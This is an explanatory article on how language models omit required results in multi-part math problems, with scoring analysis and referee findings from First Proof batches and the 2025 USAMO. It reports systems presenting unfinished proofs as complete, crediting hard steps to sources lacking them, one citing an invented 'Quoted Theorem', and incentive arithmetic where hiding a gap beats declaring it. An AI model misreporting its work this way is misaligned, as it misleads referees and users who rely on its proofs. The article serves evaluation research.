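# Incomplete answers by language models on multi-part problems, and how to detect a missing final result

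## What a complete answer to a multi-part problem must contain

A multi-part problem requires more than one thing, such as a proof and then a number, or a formula and then a list of all the cases in which it has some property. Language models now write long solutions to such problems, in mathematics up to research level. A solution can be correct in every line and still lack one of the required parts, so checking it line by line won't reveal the omission.

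A *required result* is one thing that the solver must state, compute, construct or prove. A complete answer establishes every required result, so the solver first has to know how many there are. Counting the numbered parts is unreliable because problem writers often put two requirements in one sentence.

### Kinds of required result

The simplest kinds of final result are a value and a proof of a stated claim. A closed form is harder to define. It is an explicit expression in standard operations, rather than an unevaluated sum, a recursion or a description in words, but mathematicians have never agreed on one list of those operations. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, needed a fixed list to score answers by computer. They accept finite expressions in rational and algebraic numbers, constants such as π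 and e, elementary functions, and the special functions defined in a particular software library. They reject unevaluated integrals, infinite series, limits and implicit definitions. *What is a closed-form number?* favours a narrower list, because "closed-form" suggests "explicit" and most algebraic functions (roughly, solutions of polynomial equations) have no simple explicit expression. According to Prunescu and Sauras-Altuzarra (2024), in *On the representation of number-theoretic functions by arithmetic terms*, the number of operations in a formula in a variable n must also stay fixed as n grows.

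A construction is an object the solver has to show, such as a colouring, a tiling or a strategy. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, takes its leading example from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2112. A full solution proves that no smaller number works and shows an arrangement with 2112 tiles.

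In a classification problem, the solver has to find all objects with some property. Chen (2019), in *The OTIS Excerpts*, a book for olympiad students, warns that "find all" always means two things: these objects work, and no others do. One of Chen's examples is to find every positive integer n such that 2ⁿ + 12ⁿ + 2011ⁿ is a perfect square. Remainders on division by 4 rule out every odd n above 1, and remainders on division by 3 rule out every even n. That leaves n = 1, which works because 2 + 12 + 2011 = 2025 = 45². The solution needs this last line of arithmetic because the remainders don't show that n = 1 works. If 2011 is changed to 2023, the same argument still leaves only n = 1, but 2 + 12 + 2023 = 2037 is not a square, so the new problem has no solutions.

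Proving a sharp bound also takes two steps. For a maximum, the solver proves that no case exceeds the bound and that some case reaches it. Chen illustrates this with a problem from the 2010 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the largest possible product of 2010 positive numbers satisfying aᵢaⱼ ≤ i + j whenever i < j. Pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on gives an upper bound of 2011¹⁰⁰⁵. Pairing neighbours gives 3 · 7 · 11 ⋯ 4019, and multiplying all the inequalities together and taking a root gives a third bound. All three bounds are valid, but they differ, so at most one can be the maximum. The neighbour pairing gives the right value, but the mock solution that uses it doesn't prove this because it never shows that numbers reaching the bound exist. Chen calls that step the true difficulty of the problem.

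When no case reaches the bound, the second half of the proof must instead show that cases come as close to it as one likes. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are all greater than 0 but get arbitrarily close to it, so 0 is their greatest lower bound.

A problem can require more results than it has numbered parts. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes a two-part problem that requires four results, two in each part. It concerns the operator that shifts a two-way infinite sequence one place to the right. Part (1), a single line with two equals signs, requires the solver to show that the operator's spectrum (the analogue of a matrix's eigenvalues) is the unit circle, and that all of it belongs to one type, the continuous spectrum. Part (2) asks for the operator's distance from the compact operators, which are the ones that finite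 matrices approximate well. The distance is 1, and the solver must show both that some compact operator, such as zero, lies at that distance and that none lies closer.

### A worked example

Let a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = aₙ + 2n + 1.

(a) Prove that every aₙ is a square.
(b) Give a closed form for Sₙ = a₁ + … + aₙ.
(c) Find all n that divide Sₙ.

For (a), we claim that aₙ = n². This holds for n = 1, and if aₙ = n², then aₙ₊₁ = n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

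For (b), start from the identity (k + 1)³ − k³ = 3k² + 3k + 1 and add it up for k = 1, …, n. On the left everything cancels except (n + 1)³ − 1. On the right stands 3Sₙ + 3n(n + 1)/2 + n. Solving for Sₙ gives

Sₙ = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6.

For (c), dividing Sₙ by n gives (n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, which is a whole number exactly when 6 divides (n + 1)(2n + 1). Since 2n + 1 is odd, the product is even exactly when n is odd. To check divisibility by 3, consider the remainder when n is divided by 3. If it is 1, then 3 divides 2n + 1. If it is 2, then 3 divides n + 1. If it is 0, the product leaves remainder 1, so 3 does not divide it. So n divides Sₙ exactly when n is divisible by neither 2 nor 3, that is, when n is coprime to 6. For example, 5 divides S₅ = 55, but 6 does not divide S₆ = 91.

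Now consider this answer, in which every line is true.

> (a) We have a₁ = 1². If aₙ = n², then aₙ₊₁ = n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². By induction every aₙ is a square.
>
> (b) By (a), Sₙ = 1² + 2² + … + n². Thus Sₙ is the sum of the first n squares.
>
> (c) Let n be coprime to 6. Since n is odd, the numbers 2, 4, …, 2n leave the same remainders on division by n as 1, 2, …, n, in some order. Squaring and adding shows that 4Sₙ and Sₙ leave the same remainder, so n divides 3Sₙ. Since 3 does not divide n, n divides Sₙ. Hence every n coprime to 6 has the required property.

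The problem has three letters and four required results, because (c) is a classification.

| Required result | What the answer contains | Established? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Every aₙ is a square | A full induction | Yes |
| (b) A closed form for Sₙ | The definition of Sₙ, rewritten with the help of (a) | No |
| (c) Every n coprime to 6 divides Sₙ | A full proof | Yes |
| (c) No other n divides Sₙ | Nothing | No |

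The entry for (b) is the same whichever list of operations one adopts. Computing S₁₀₀₀ from the "sum of the first n squares" takes 1,000 squarings and 999 additions, and the count grows with n, whereas the formula takes six operations for any n.

The argument in (c) is correct and rather neat. It never uses a formula for Sₙ, so the lack of one causes no errors later in the answer. But the argument cannot prove the other direction, since for even n the doubled numbers no longer run through all the remainders, and for n divisible by 3 the last step fails. Trying small cases would not prove it either, because S₂ = 5 and S₃ = 14 settle only n = 2 and n = 3 and leave infinitely many n to check.

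### Omissions and other faults

An *omission* is a required result that the answer never establishes, however good the rest is. The flawed answer has two omissions but no errors, which are a separate kind of flaw.

A wrong result or an error in mid-argument leaves a false statement that a reader can catch, but an omission may not. Suppose (b) had ended with Sₙ = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/3. Trying n = 1 exposes the error, since the formula gives 2 and S₁ is 1. Or suppose a proof of (c) contained the sentence "if 3 does not divide n, then 3 divides 2n + 1". That sentence is false for n = 2, but the conclusion the solver wants from it, that 3 divides (n + 1)(2n + 1), is true, and one more line repairs the proof.

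A *declared gap* is an omission that the writer, human or model, admits in the answer, for example by writing "I have not found a formula for Sₙ." It earns no more credit for (b) than leaving the formula out without comment, but the reader knows what remains to be done. Kong and colleagues tell the models they test that admitting uncertainty about a step is much better than asserting something incorrect.

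A *substitution* is a proof of a weaker or different statement in place of the required one. If (b) had contained a proof that Sₙ lies between n³/3 and (n + 1)³/3, the reader would have a true and useful estimate but no closed form. Substitutions are probably harder to notice than silence, because the reader finds a finished proof where they expect one. Kong and colleagues give the example of a model that replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M, which leaves out the case where x goes to minus infinity.

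Whether a flaw counts as a substitution or an omission depends on how finely one lists the requirements. If (c) is listed as a single result, the flawed answer substitutes a one-way statement for a two-way one. The same answer gives one direction and omits the other when the two are listed separately. The finer list is more useful because it shows what is missing.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports all these faults in research-level solutions too, but how often each occurs is hard to say. Zhang and colleagues assigned one main cause to every proof that fell short of full marks, and put 20.0% of them under "Wrong Mathematical Target", where the model proved or optimised the wrong statement. They counted incomplete case analysis separately. Kong and colleagues classed 41 of the 94 failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as strategy errors, which include misreading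 the problem, and only 2 as structural errors, which include unfinished arguments. Neither count measures how often models leave out part of an answer, because a proof that misreads the question and also stops short appears under only one heading, and the strategy errors include attempts to refute a true statement, which are wrong results rather than omissions.

Leaving out routine steps does not stop a proof from establishing its result, and every written proof leaves some out. Graders can be too strict about this. When GPT-5.5 graded proofs for Kong and colleagues, it rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about details that mathematicians conventionally skip. Chen sensibly advises contestants to write a solution that a student who had not solved the problem could not plausibly have written.

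Zhang and colleagues print an answer that is a borderline case for Chen's rule. The problem, from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, places the numbers 1 to n² on an n × n board. An "uphill path" starts at a number smaller than all its neighbours and climbs from square to adjacent square, and the solver has to find the smallest possible number of such paths. GPT-5.5 proved that there are always at least 2n² − 2n + 1. To show that some board attains this bound, it cited a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" without specifying which squares the pattern deletes. The judge model (a language model that grades another model's answer) gave the proof 6 points out of 7, but a separate program that checks explicit boards gave the construction no credit. By Chen's rule the construction is missing, because someone who knew only that such a board exists could have written the same sentence.

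### Two scores

The *per-part score* of an answer is the share of required results that it establishes. The *all-parts score* is 1 if the answer establishes every required result and 0 otherwise. For a problem with m required results, let xᵢ be 1 if the answer establishes the i-th and 0 if it does not. Then

per-part score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ)/m,
all-parts score = x₁ · x₂ ⋯ xₘ.

The flawed answer above has a per-part score of 2/4 and an all-parts score of 0. A grader who counted the lettered parts (a), (b) and (c) would give it a per-part score of 1/3, so graders need to use the same list of parts to compare per-part scores. The all-parts score is 0 on either list.

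Benchmarks often use rules that match neither definition. Zhang and colleagues lower the proof score when the construction fails, from 7 to 6 or from 6 to 1, and the uphill-path answer received 1 point out of 7. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instructs one judge model to grade only final answers, marking a missing answer incorrect and accepting a correct one even if the explanation is faulty. Under that rule, a solver could answer (c) with "exactly the n coprime to 6", prove only half of the claim, and receive full credit.

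The gap between the per-part score and the all-parts score widens as the number of required results grows. Suppose a problem requires five results, and a model establishes each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average per-part score is 95%, but the average all-parts score is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, so only about 77% of answers are complete. With ten required results, it would be about 60%. Most incomplete answers still have a high per-part score. With five results, 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 20.4% of all answers lack exactly one result and only about 2.3% lack more, so nine out of ten incomplete answers contain four of the five results.

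The 77% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. Required results often depend on one another. Once a solver has the closed form for Sₙ, both directions of (c) take a few lines, and a solver who misreads the definition of aₙ may get every result wrong. Failures then occur together in the same answers, and the all-parts score rises above 77%. If all five results always failed together, it would reach 95%. A limit on length or effort could instead lower the score, because space or effort used on one part is not available for another. If no answer lacked more than one result, 25% of answers would lack one and the all-parts score would be 75%. An average per-part score of 95% on five required results can therefore mean that anywhere from 75% to 95% of answers are complete.

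A single success rate also probably does not fit every kind of requirement. On the problems where Zhang and colleagues demanded an explicit construction, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 both produced valid ones 75.0% of the time, while their average proof scores were 72.3% and 66.3%. If a model establishes each of four required results 99% of the time and the fifth, final result 79% of the time, its average per-part score is 95%, even though about one answer in five lacks the final result.

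## First Proof: what referees found missing in research-level solutions

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not yet made public. Its second batch, from June 2026, is a good source on omissions in research mathematics because experts read every solution and the organisers published summaries of what they found. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

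### How the second batch worked

Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to 30 minutes each, and no model solved any of the ten. Abouzaid and colleagues, who organised the test, then ran four systems, giving each 24 hours for the whole set and no human help.

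- System A was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.
- System B was the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, which also used GPT-5.5 Pro.
- System C was GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, with one prompt per problem.
- System D was Momus, from Princeton, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Systems A, B and D are *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times to divide up the work and check it. Server errors stopped System A on Problem 6, which left 39 submissions. Below, "4B" means System B's answer to Problem 4.

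Thirty expert referees graded the submissions, with two or three assigned to each, without knowing which system had written it. They chose between four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two count as a pass. The organisers told referees to choose minor rather than major revisions for an error or gap if they felt sure that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. Bad writing or poor citation could not lower the grade of a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions.

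These grades measure how much work it would take to repair a solution, not how much of the question it answers. If a solution lacks one of four required results, its per-part score is 3/4 no matter how hard the missing result is. The referees would pass the solution if the missing result could be worked out in an afternoon, but fail it if that result were the entire difficulty of the problem.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every decision and every referee's vote. Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed: six from System A, five each from B and C, and one from D. Seven problems had at least one passing solution. On Problems 8 and 10 the best grade was major revisions, and on Problem 4 the editors rejected all four submissions.

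### What the failed solutions lacked

The table sorts the 22 failures by the main fault described in the editors' summaries. The sorting is rough because several submissions had more than one fault.

| Main fault | Submissions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The answer admits that it is unfinished | 2D, 4A, 5B, 5D, 9D | 5 |
| The answer addresses a different statement | 4B, 10B, 10D | 3 |
| The answer asserts the hard step or credits it to the literature | 3B, 3C, 4C, 5C, 6D, 8A, 8C, 10C | 8 |
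| The answer argues for a false conclusion | 1D, 3D, 8D | 3 |
| Other errors and gaps | 4D, 8B, 10A | 3 |

The clearest case of a missing final result is 9D. Problem 9 concerns the coinvariant algebra, which is built from several sets of n variables. A generating function records the sizes of the algebra's pieces. This function can be written as a sum of standard polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and each coefficient corresponds to a diagram of boxes. The problem asks for a "combinatorial interpretation" of the coefficients whose diagram is a hook, meaning one row and one column that share a corner. To give one, the solver has to describe a collection of objects and prove that the coefficient counts them.

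Systems A, B and C all passed, though each found a different collection and none matched the one in the human solution. System A counted ordered set partitions, which are ways to split a set into blocks and order the blocks. System D gave no formula and no collection, only a strategy that might lead to one. Its answer opens with a statement that the solution is partial, but much of the rest reads like a complete one, so someone who started in the middle could easily miss the admission. The instructions for judge models in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treat an absent conclusion as a substantial fault when the solver has "not meaningfully attempted" it. Even a strict rule like this can be hard to apply here, because a bare strategy is arguably an attempt.

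A single sentence in Problem 2 requires two results. The problem concerns certain piecewise flat ways of placing a Möbius band in space, where the band is formed by joining the ends of a strip of width 1 with a twist. The solver has to prove that √3 is the greatest lower bound of the lengths for which such a placement exists. This requires proving that no shorter band works and constructing bands with lengths arbitrarily close to √3. Systems A, B and C did both. For the first half, System D relied on a published theorem by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, but the theorem does not cover these placements. For the second half, it gave a vague heuristic instead of an explicit construction. System D did label its solution as partial.

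#### Declared gaps

Problem 4 involves two four-dimensional boxes and a map that wraps the first around to cover the second without enlarging the area of any surface. The solver has to prove that if the shortest side of the first box is short enough compared with that of the second, then the first box must be large in at least one of two other senses, each given by an inequality between side lengths. The first half of System A's answer went beyond the existing literature, and the answer included a clear statement that the result was not proved. It ended by reducing the problem to a complicated inequality, with no argument that the inequality is true or easier to prove than the original result. One of the two referees voted for major revisions, but the editors rejected the answer.

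*ProofCouncil* (2026), written by System A's developers, reports that the system often got stuck patching one specific issue in a proof without moving closer to a full solution. Such a loop might leave an unproved inequality at the end of a long reduction, although the summary of 4A doesn't show that this happened. Problem 4 was the most expensive of the ten for System A, at $951.

Problem 5 describes a curve, pinned at both ends, that changes under diffusion, random noise and a sharp push wherever it touches zero. The task is to determine whether the system has more than one *invariant measure*, a probability distribution for the curve that stays the same over time. System A proved that there is at most one, with a new argument that the referees rated essentially flawless.

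Systems B and D instead showed that an invariant measure exists. This was already known in the literature, and the problem did not ask for it, because "at most one" is a claim only about uniqueness. System B also listed conditions that would imply uniqueness, but acknowledged that it had not verified any of them for this equation. System D also acknowledged what it had left out. Each answer therefore contains sound mathematics but has a per-part score of 0. A reader who remembers that "existence and uniqueness" usually go together might think these answers are half done.

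#### Substitutions

In 4B, System B proved a different and weaker theorem than the one in the problem. The weaker theorem follows from standard facts, and the answer spends a long time on trivial matters. It also contains an intermediate estimate that appears in the human solution, but one referee pointed out that System B never uses it to prove anything. A reader comparing the two solutions could easily mistake the shared estimate for evidence of partial success.

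Problem 10 asks for a proof that certain algebras of operators have a property called *proper proximality*. System D invented a definition of the property and cited a paper that predates the real definition for algebras of this kind, so its argument had no bearing on the problem. The referees found that System B's answer did not address the problem either. A substituted definition is probably harder to spot than a substituted theorem, because the final statement can still match the problem word for word.

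#### The hard step, assumed

The largest group of failures consists of answers that assert or cite the hardest step instead of proving it. In the most extreme case, 4C, System C stated a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to Problem 4 and credited it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such statement. The rest of the answer correctly derives the required result from the invented theorem, so checking the deduction alone would not have revealed the fault.

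The citation in 5C was closer to the truth. System C's solution was presented as a complete and unconditional proof of uniqueness. Its argument needed a certain property to hold at every starting point, but the cited result gives the property only at almost every starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The solution itself labeled the stronger version the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error, which is understandable because the cited result exists and differs from what the proof needs by one word.

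Problem 8 is about matroids, a combinatorial abstraction of linear independence. Each matroid has *flats*, which are analogous to subspaces. The problem is whether an operation that reverses the order of the flats and undoes itself when repeated can be extended to a larger ordered family, the tropical linear spaces. It can, but the proof also has to construct the extended operation and verify that it sends every tropical linear space to a tropical linear space. Before the test, the contributors gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the answer and the construction, and a 40–50% chance of producing a correct verification.

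None of the four systems passed. System C wrote clearly and at length about the easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, appealing to standard arguments and citing important works with no bearing on the claim. System A presented its missing step as a known fact and cited two sources. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on that supposed fact and came to think that it is probably true and that proving it would take substantial work.

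In 6D the assertion comes at the very end. Problem 6 starts from a tree whose vertices carry whole-number weights. These define a lattice, a grid-like set of elements that one can add and multiply. The solver must prove that at least one vertex is irreducible, meaning it is not the sum of two nonzero lattice elements whose product is zero or more. System D set out definitions, split the proof into cases and solved an easy case, then used an unjustified claim to declare the theorem proved. The referees found no mathematical errors before that claim.

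### Detail in the wrong places

Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the referee reports, in which the systems worked out routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. Like 8C and 6D, 1D fits this pattern. It spends most of its length verifying a hypothesis that the argument did not need, and it reaches a false conclusion.

The systems may have written mostly about the easy parts because they could not do the hard ones, not because of a bad writing habit. That probably explains much of what happened on Problems 4, 6 and 8, but solutions that passed had the same imbalance. On Problem 7, which asks whether a certain geometric complex can always shrink to a point, all four systems found a valid counterexample, but they explained standard facts more fully than necessary and left out some less standard arguments. System B's passing solution to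 Problem 9 justifies a step by noting that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. So the amount of detail in these answers is a poor guide to which parts are difficult, even when the answer is right.

This makes refereeing slow. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Abouzaid as listing "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings of the batch. Human authors usually write the most where they expect doubt, so a referee can use length to decide where to read closely. With these submissions, referees had to work out the hard step themselves and then look for it.

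### For which p?

Problem 3 is short to state, and it shows how unclear the word "complete" can be. Take non-negative weights w₁, …, wₘ that add up to 1. For each weight, toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, and let X be the total weight of the heads. The average value of X is p. The problem asks for which values of p the inequality

Pr[X ≥ p] ≥ p

is true. It has to hold for every choice of weights. If a single weight equals 1 and p is positive, X reaches p exactly when that one coin lands heads, so the probability is p. The question is therefore when no other choice of weights does worse.

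This is a classification problem, so the solver must prove the inequality for the good values of p and find a counterexample for each bad one. The bad values are the easy part. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, three weights of 1/3 give a counterexample. One head is not enough, and the probability of at least two heads is 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p. At p = 0.4, it is 0.352. For p between 1/2 and 1, two weights of 1/2 give a counterexample, because both coins must land heads and p² is less than p. The value p = 1/2 is good because X and 1 − X then have the same distribution and at least one of them is always 1/2 or more, and p = 1 is good because every coin lands heads.

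That leaves the range from 0 to 1/3. For p = 1/n, where n is a whole number, Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, credit a neat proof to Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz. Each weight is thrown into one of n boxes at random. Each box receives each weight with probability 1/n, so its total has the same distribution as X. The n totals sum to 1, so at least one box always holds 1/n or more. By symmetry, each box does so with probability at least 1/n.

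Milojević and Sudakov, who contributed the problem, extend this to fractions p = k/n by choosing k of the n boxes at random. The chosen boxes together have the distribution of X. Subtracting 1/n from each box's total gives n numbers that add up to 0. The inequality holds if at least a fraction k/n of all choices of k of these numbers have a sum of zero or more. This is the conclusion of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which dates from 1988 and covers every n ≥ 4k.

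The conjecture was open at the time of the test. The best general theorem, by Alexey Pokrovskiy, required n to be at least 10⁴⁶ times k, so Milojević and Sudakov could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and for the values 1/n. They conjecture that it holds for p up to 1/3. In a statement registered before the test, they wrote that proving this might be about as hard as fully solving the old conjecture. The reference solution therefore left almost the whole range from 0 to 1/3 undecided.

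System A found counterexamples for all the bad values and proved the inequality for p = 1/k. It also proved it for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6, which appears to be new. It did not make the link to the conjecture, so it missed Pokrovskiy's theorem. All three referees voted for minor revisions because of the citations, not the mathematics.

The range has since shrunk. In *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture* (November 2026), Fan and Chen proved the conjecture for every n ≥ 4k, which settles the inequality up to p = 1/4.

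| Values of p | Settled by the reference solution | Settled by 3A | Settled once Fan and Chen's theorem is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < p ≤ 10⁻⁴⁶ | All | 1/k and 2/k | All |
| 10⁻⁴⁶ < p ≤ 1/4 | 1/k | 1/k and 2/k | All |
| 1/4 < p < 1/3 | None | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| p = 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1/3 < p ≤ 1 | All | All | All |

System A's result is the only one of these that covers any part of the gap between 1/4 and 1/3, and it covers only the value 2/7. Simply extending the old conjecture will not close the gap, because Milojević and Sudakov point out that its conclusion fails for large k when n/k is between 3 and about 3.148. They propose a version restricted to lists of numbers like those that come from the boxes, which would still be enough.

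#### What counts as complete

Suppose a grader requires three results for Problem 3: the bad values fail, the values 1/2 and 1 work, and every p up to 1/3 works. 3A establishes two of them, so its per-part score is 2/3 and its all-parts score is 0. The reference solution gets the same scores. Grading 3A against the reference instead would not help much, because each settles values that the other leaves open. The referees passed 3A because they judged that what System A had proved was correct and partly new.

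The rejected answers show why this was reasonable. Systems B and C tried to cover the whole range from 0 to 1/3, and their answers would have been complete if their lemmas had held. System B's central lemma is false, and the referees constructed a counterexample. A slightly weaker version of System C's corresponding lemma would be a form of another open conjecture, and the sources System C cites do not contain the lemma. System D proved the cases p = 1/k and then asserted that these values and 0 are the only good ones, but 2/7 is a counterexample. A grader who considered only how much of the question each answer appeared to settle would have ranked 3B and 3C above 3A.

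Still, counting Problem 3 as solved is misleading. A "for which" question asks for all the values, and nobody could supply them in June or in November. If a pass required a complete answer to the question as written, the number of problems solved would fall from seven to six, and System A's total from six to five, level with B and C. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten "basically right", a count that depends on accepting the incomplete answer to Problem 3. It would have been better to ask for the largest set of p that the solver could handle and a statement of what remained open, so that the expected answer included the omission.

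A few months later, in September 2026, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran a newer UCLA harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems and recorded ten passes. Nine were full solutions according to the harness's own model-based review, and the tenth was a partial answer to Problem 3. They state that ten passes do not mean ten complete proofs, but a reader who sees only "10/10" would think so. Ansatz accumulated 4,102 accepted intermediate statements on Problem 3, about 82% of its total for the whole batch, without settling the problem.

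### A prompt that rules out partial answers

The prompt for System C asked for a complete and rigorous proof, with every intermediate statement either fully proved or carefully cited. It also told the model to work very hard and said "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that cannot find a proof cannot obey this, because it must return something eventually. Admitting a gap breaks the instruction more visibly than covering the gap with a citation, so such prompts might lead models to hide gaps they would otherwise declare.

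The results fit that expectation. System C failed on five problems, and the editors mention no declared gap in their summaries of those solutions. In all five, a citation or an appeal to standard arguments replaces the hard step. On Problem 5, Systems B and D flagged uniqueness as unproved, while System C presented it as proved.

System C had only five failures, too few to show that it declares gaps less often than Systems A and B. Those two systems, which relied on the same model, had eight failures between them and declared a gap in two, 4A and 5B. If the two declared gaps had fallen at random among all 13 failures, the probability that neither belonged to System C would be (8/13) × (7/12), or about 36%. Systems A and B also credited hard steps to sources that do not contain them, in 8A and 3B, so this error does not depend on System C's prompt.

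The systems differed in other ways too. System C answered each problem in a single run, whereas a harness that checks its own drafts may find that a proof is unfinished before it answers. Running System A on Problem 4 cost $951, compared with $10 for System C. System D declared gaps in three of its nine failures, but it ran on a different model. Its developers also reported that timeouts corrupted some runs and caused the controlling program to insert disclaimers, so some of the declared gaps may have come from that program rather than the model.

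A proper test would give one model the same problems with and without the sentence about not returning. Even a small test could be informative. If the model normally declared a gap in a quarter of its failures, and the strict prompt made no difference, the chance of seeing no declared gaps in 11 failures would be about 4% (0.75¹¹).

### Negative scores in the third batch

In the second batch, the editors penalized hidden gaps no more than declared ones. They rejected both 4A, which made real progress and marked where its argument stopped, and 4C, which relied on an invented theorem. The grading therefore gave systems no incentive to disclose gaps.

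First Proof (2026) changed the scoring in the third batch, whose results appeared on October 14. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) says that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale runs from −1 to 1, and a submission counts as correct if it averages at least 0.5. The organisers introduced negative scores so that systems would decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that a declined problem scored zero.

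| System | Base model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, mainly GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

For example, suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that is right with probability q has an expected score of 2q − 1 if it submits, so it should submit only if q is above one half. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, was the only system to withhold answers, and it solved three of the five problems it answered. Humanize withheld none, and the referees found major errors in all its submissions.

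The same arithmetic applies to a solver whose proof has one missing step. If the solver submits nothing, the score is 0. If it hides the gap and the referees find it with probability d, the expected score is 1 − 2d. Hiding the gap has a higher expected score than withholding the proof whenever the referees would miss it more than half the time. Negative scores therefore discourage hidden gaps only to the extent that referees can find them, which is not getting much easier. A third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for exposition.

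The headline results, however, count only problems solved, so declining a problem scores the same as answering it incorrectly. This gives developers who care about that count an incentive to submit an answer to every problem.

An average correctness score also cannot distinguish an omission from an error. On a problem about geodesic boundaries, GPT-6 Astra received 0.67 and passed. That score could come from two referees giving 1 and a third giving 0, and the third might have objected to a false lemma or to a missing case. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had a model compare their own third-batch results with the published answers, they included a separate category for runs that had "proved strictly less", which First Proof's correctness scale lacks.

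## The 2025 USA Math Olympiad: training that rewards one final answer

First Proof's organisers used negative scores to discourage hidden gaps, but a contest can only influence how developers set up their systems, whereas scoring during training changes the model itself. Developers trained the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, mainly on problems with one checkable answer. In March 2025, those models did badly on a test that required proofs for olympiad problems.

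### Full solutions, graded by hand

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must prove their answers. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to language models within hours of their release, too soon for solutions to have entered the training data. Each model attempted every problem four times. In the prompt, the researchers asked for all steps of the proof and warned that merely stating the result was not enough.

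Four experts with national-team experience wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them graded each solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, about 25%. Three models released after the competition and added to the comparison later, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points. The other seven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks. The same models did far better on problems that require only a final answer, as *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from recent competitions, also found.

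The journalist Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. He adds that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 a year later. A fairly small model called SU-01 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2026 USAMO, matching the best of 340 human contestants (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*).

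The graders in 2025 sorted the first fault in each solution into one of four types: faulty logic, an unproved assumption, a wrong strategy, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, often called an essential step "trivial" and moved on. None of the four types covers missing results, so the study can't show how often models left out part of what a problem required.

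The marking schemes gave points for separate steps, but the final step could be worth very little. Problem 1 requires a proof that a number N with a certain property exists, and choosing a suitable N earned one point out of seven.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem rather than admitting a gap. The exceptions that Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

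### Answers in boxes

Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a training program can find it in a long text. Petrov and colleagues found boxes throughout the olympiad solutions, although most of the problems had no final answer.

Their best example comes from Problem 5, which asks for all positive integers k such that

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ)/(n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n, where the C(n,i) are binomial coefficients. The answer is all even k. Ruling out the odd ones takes one line. For n = 2 the numerator is 2 + 2ᵏ, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 when k is odd. The hard half is to prove that every even k works.

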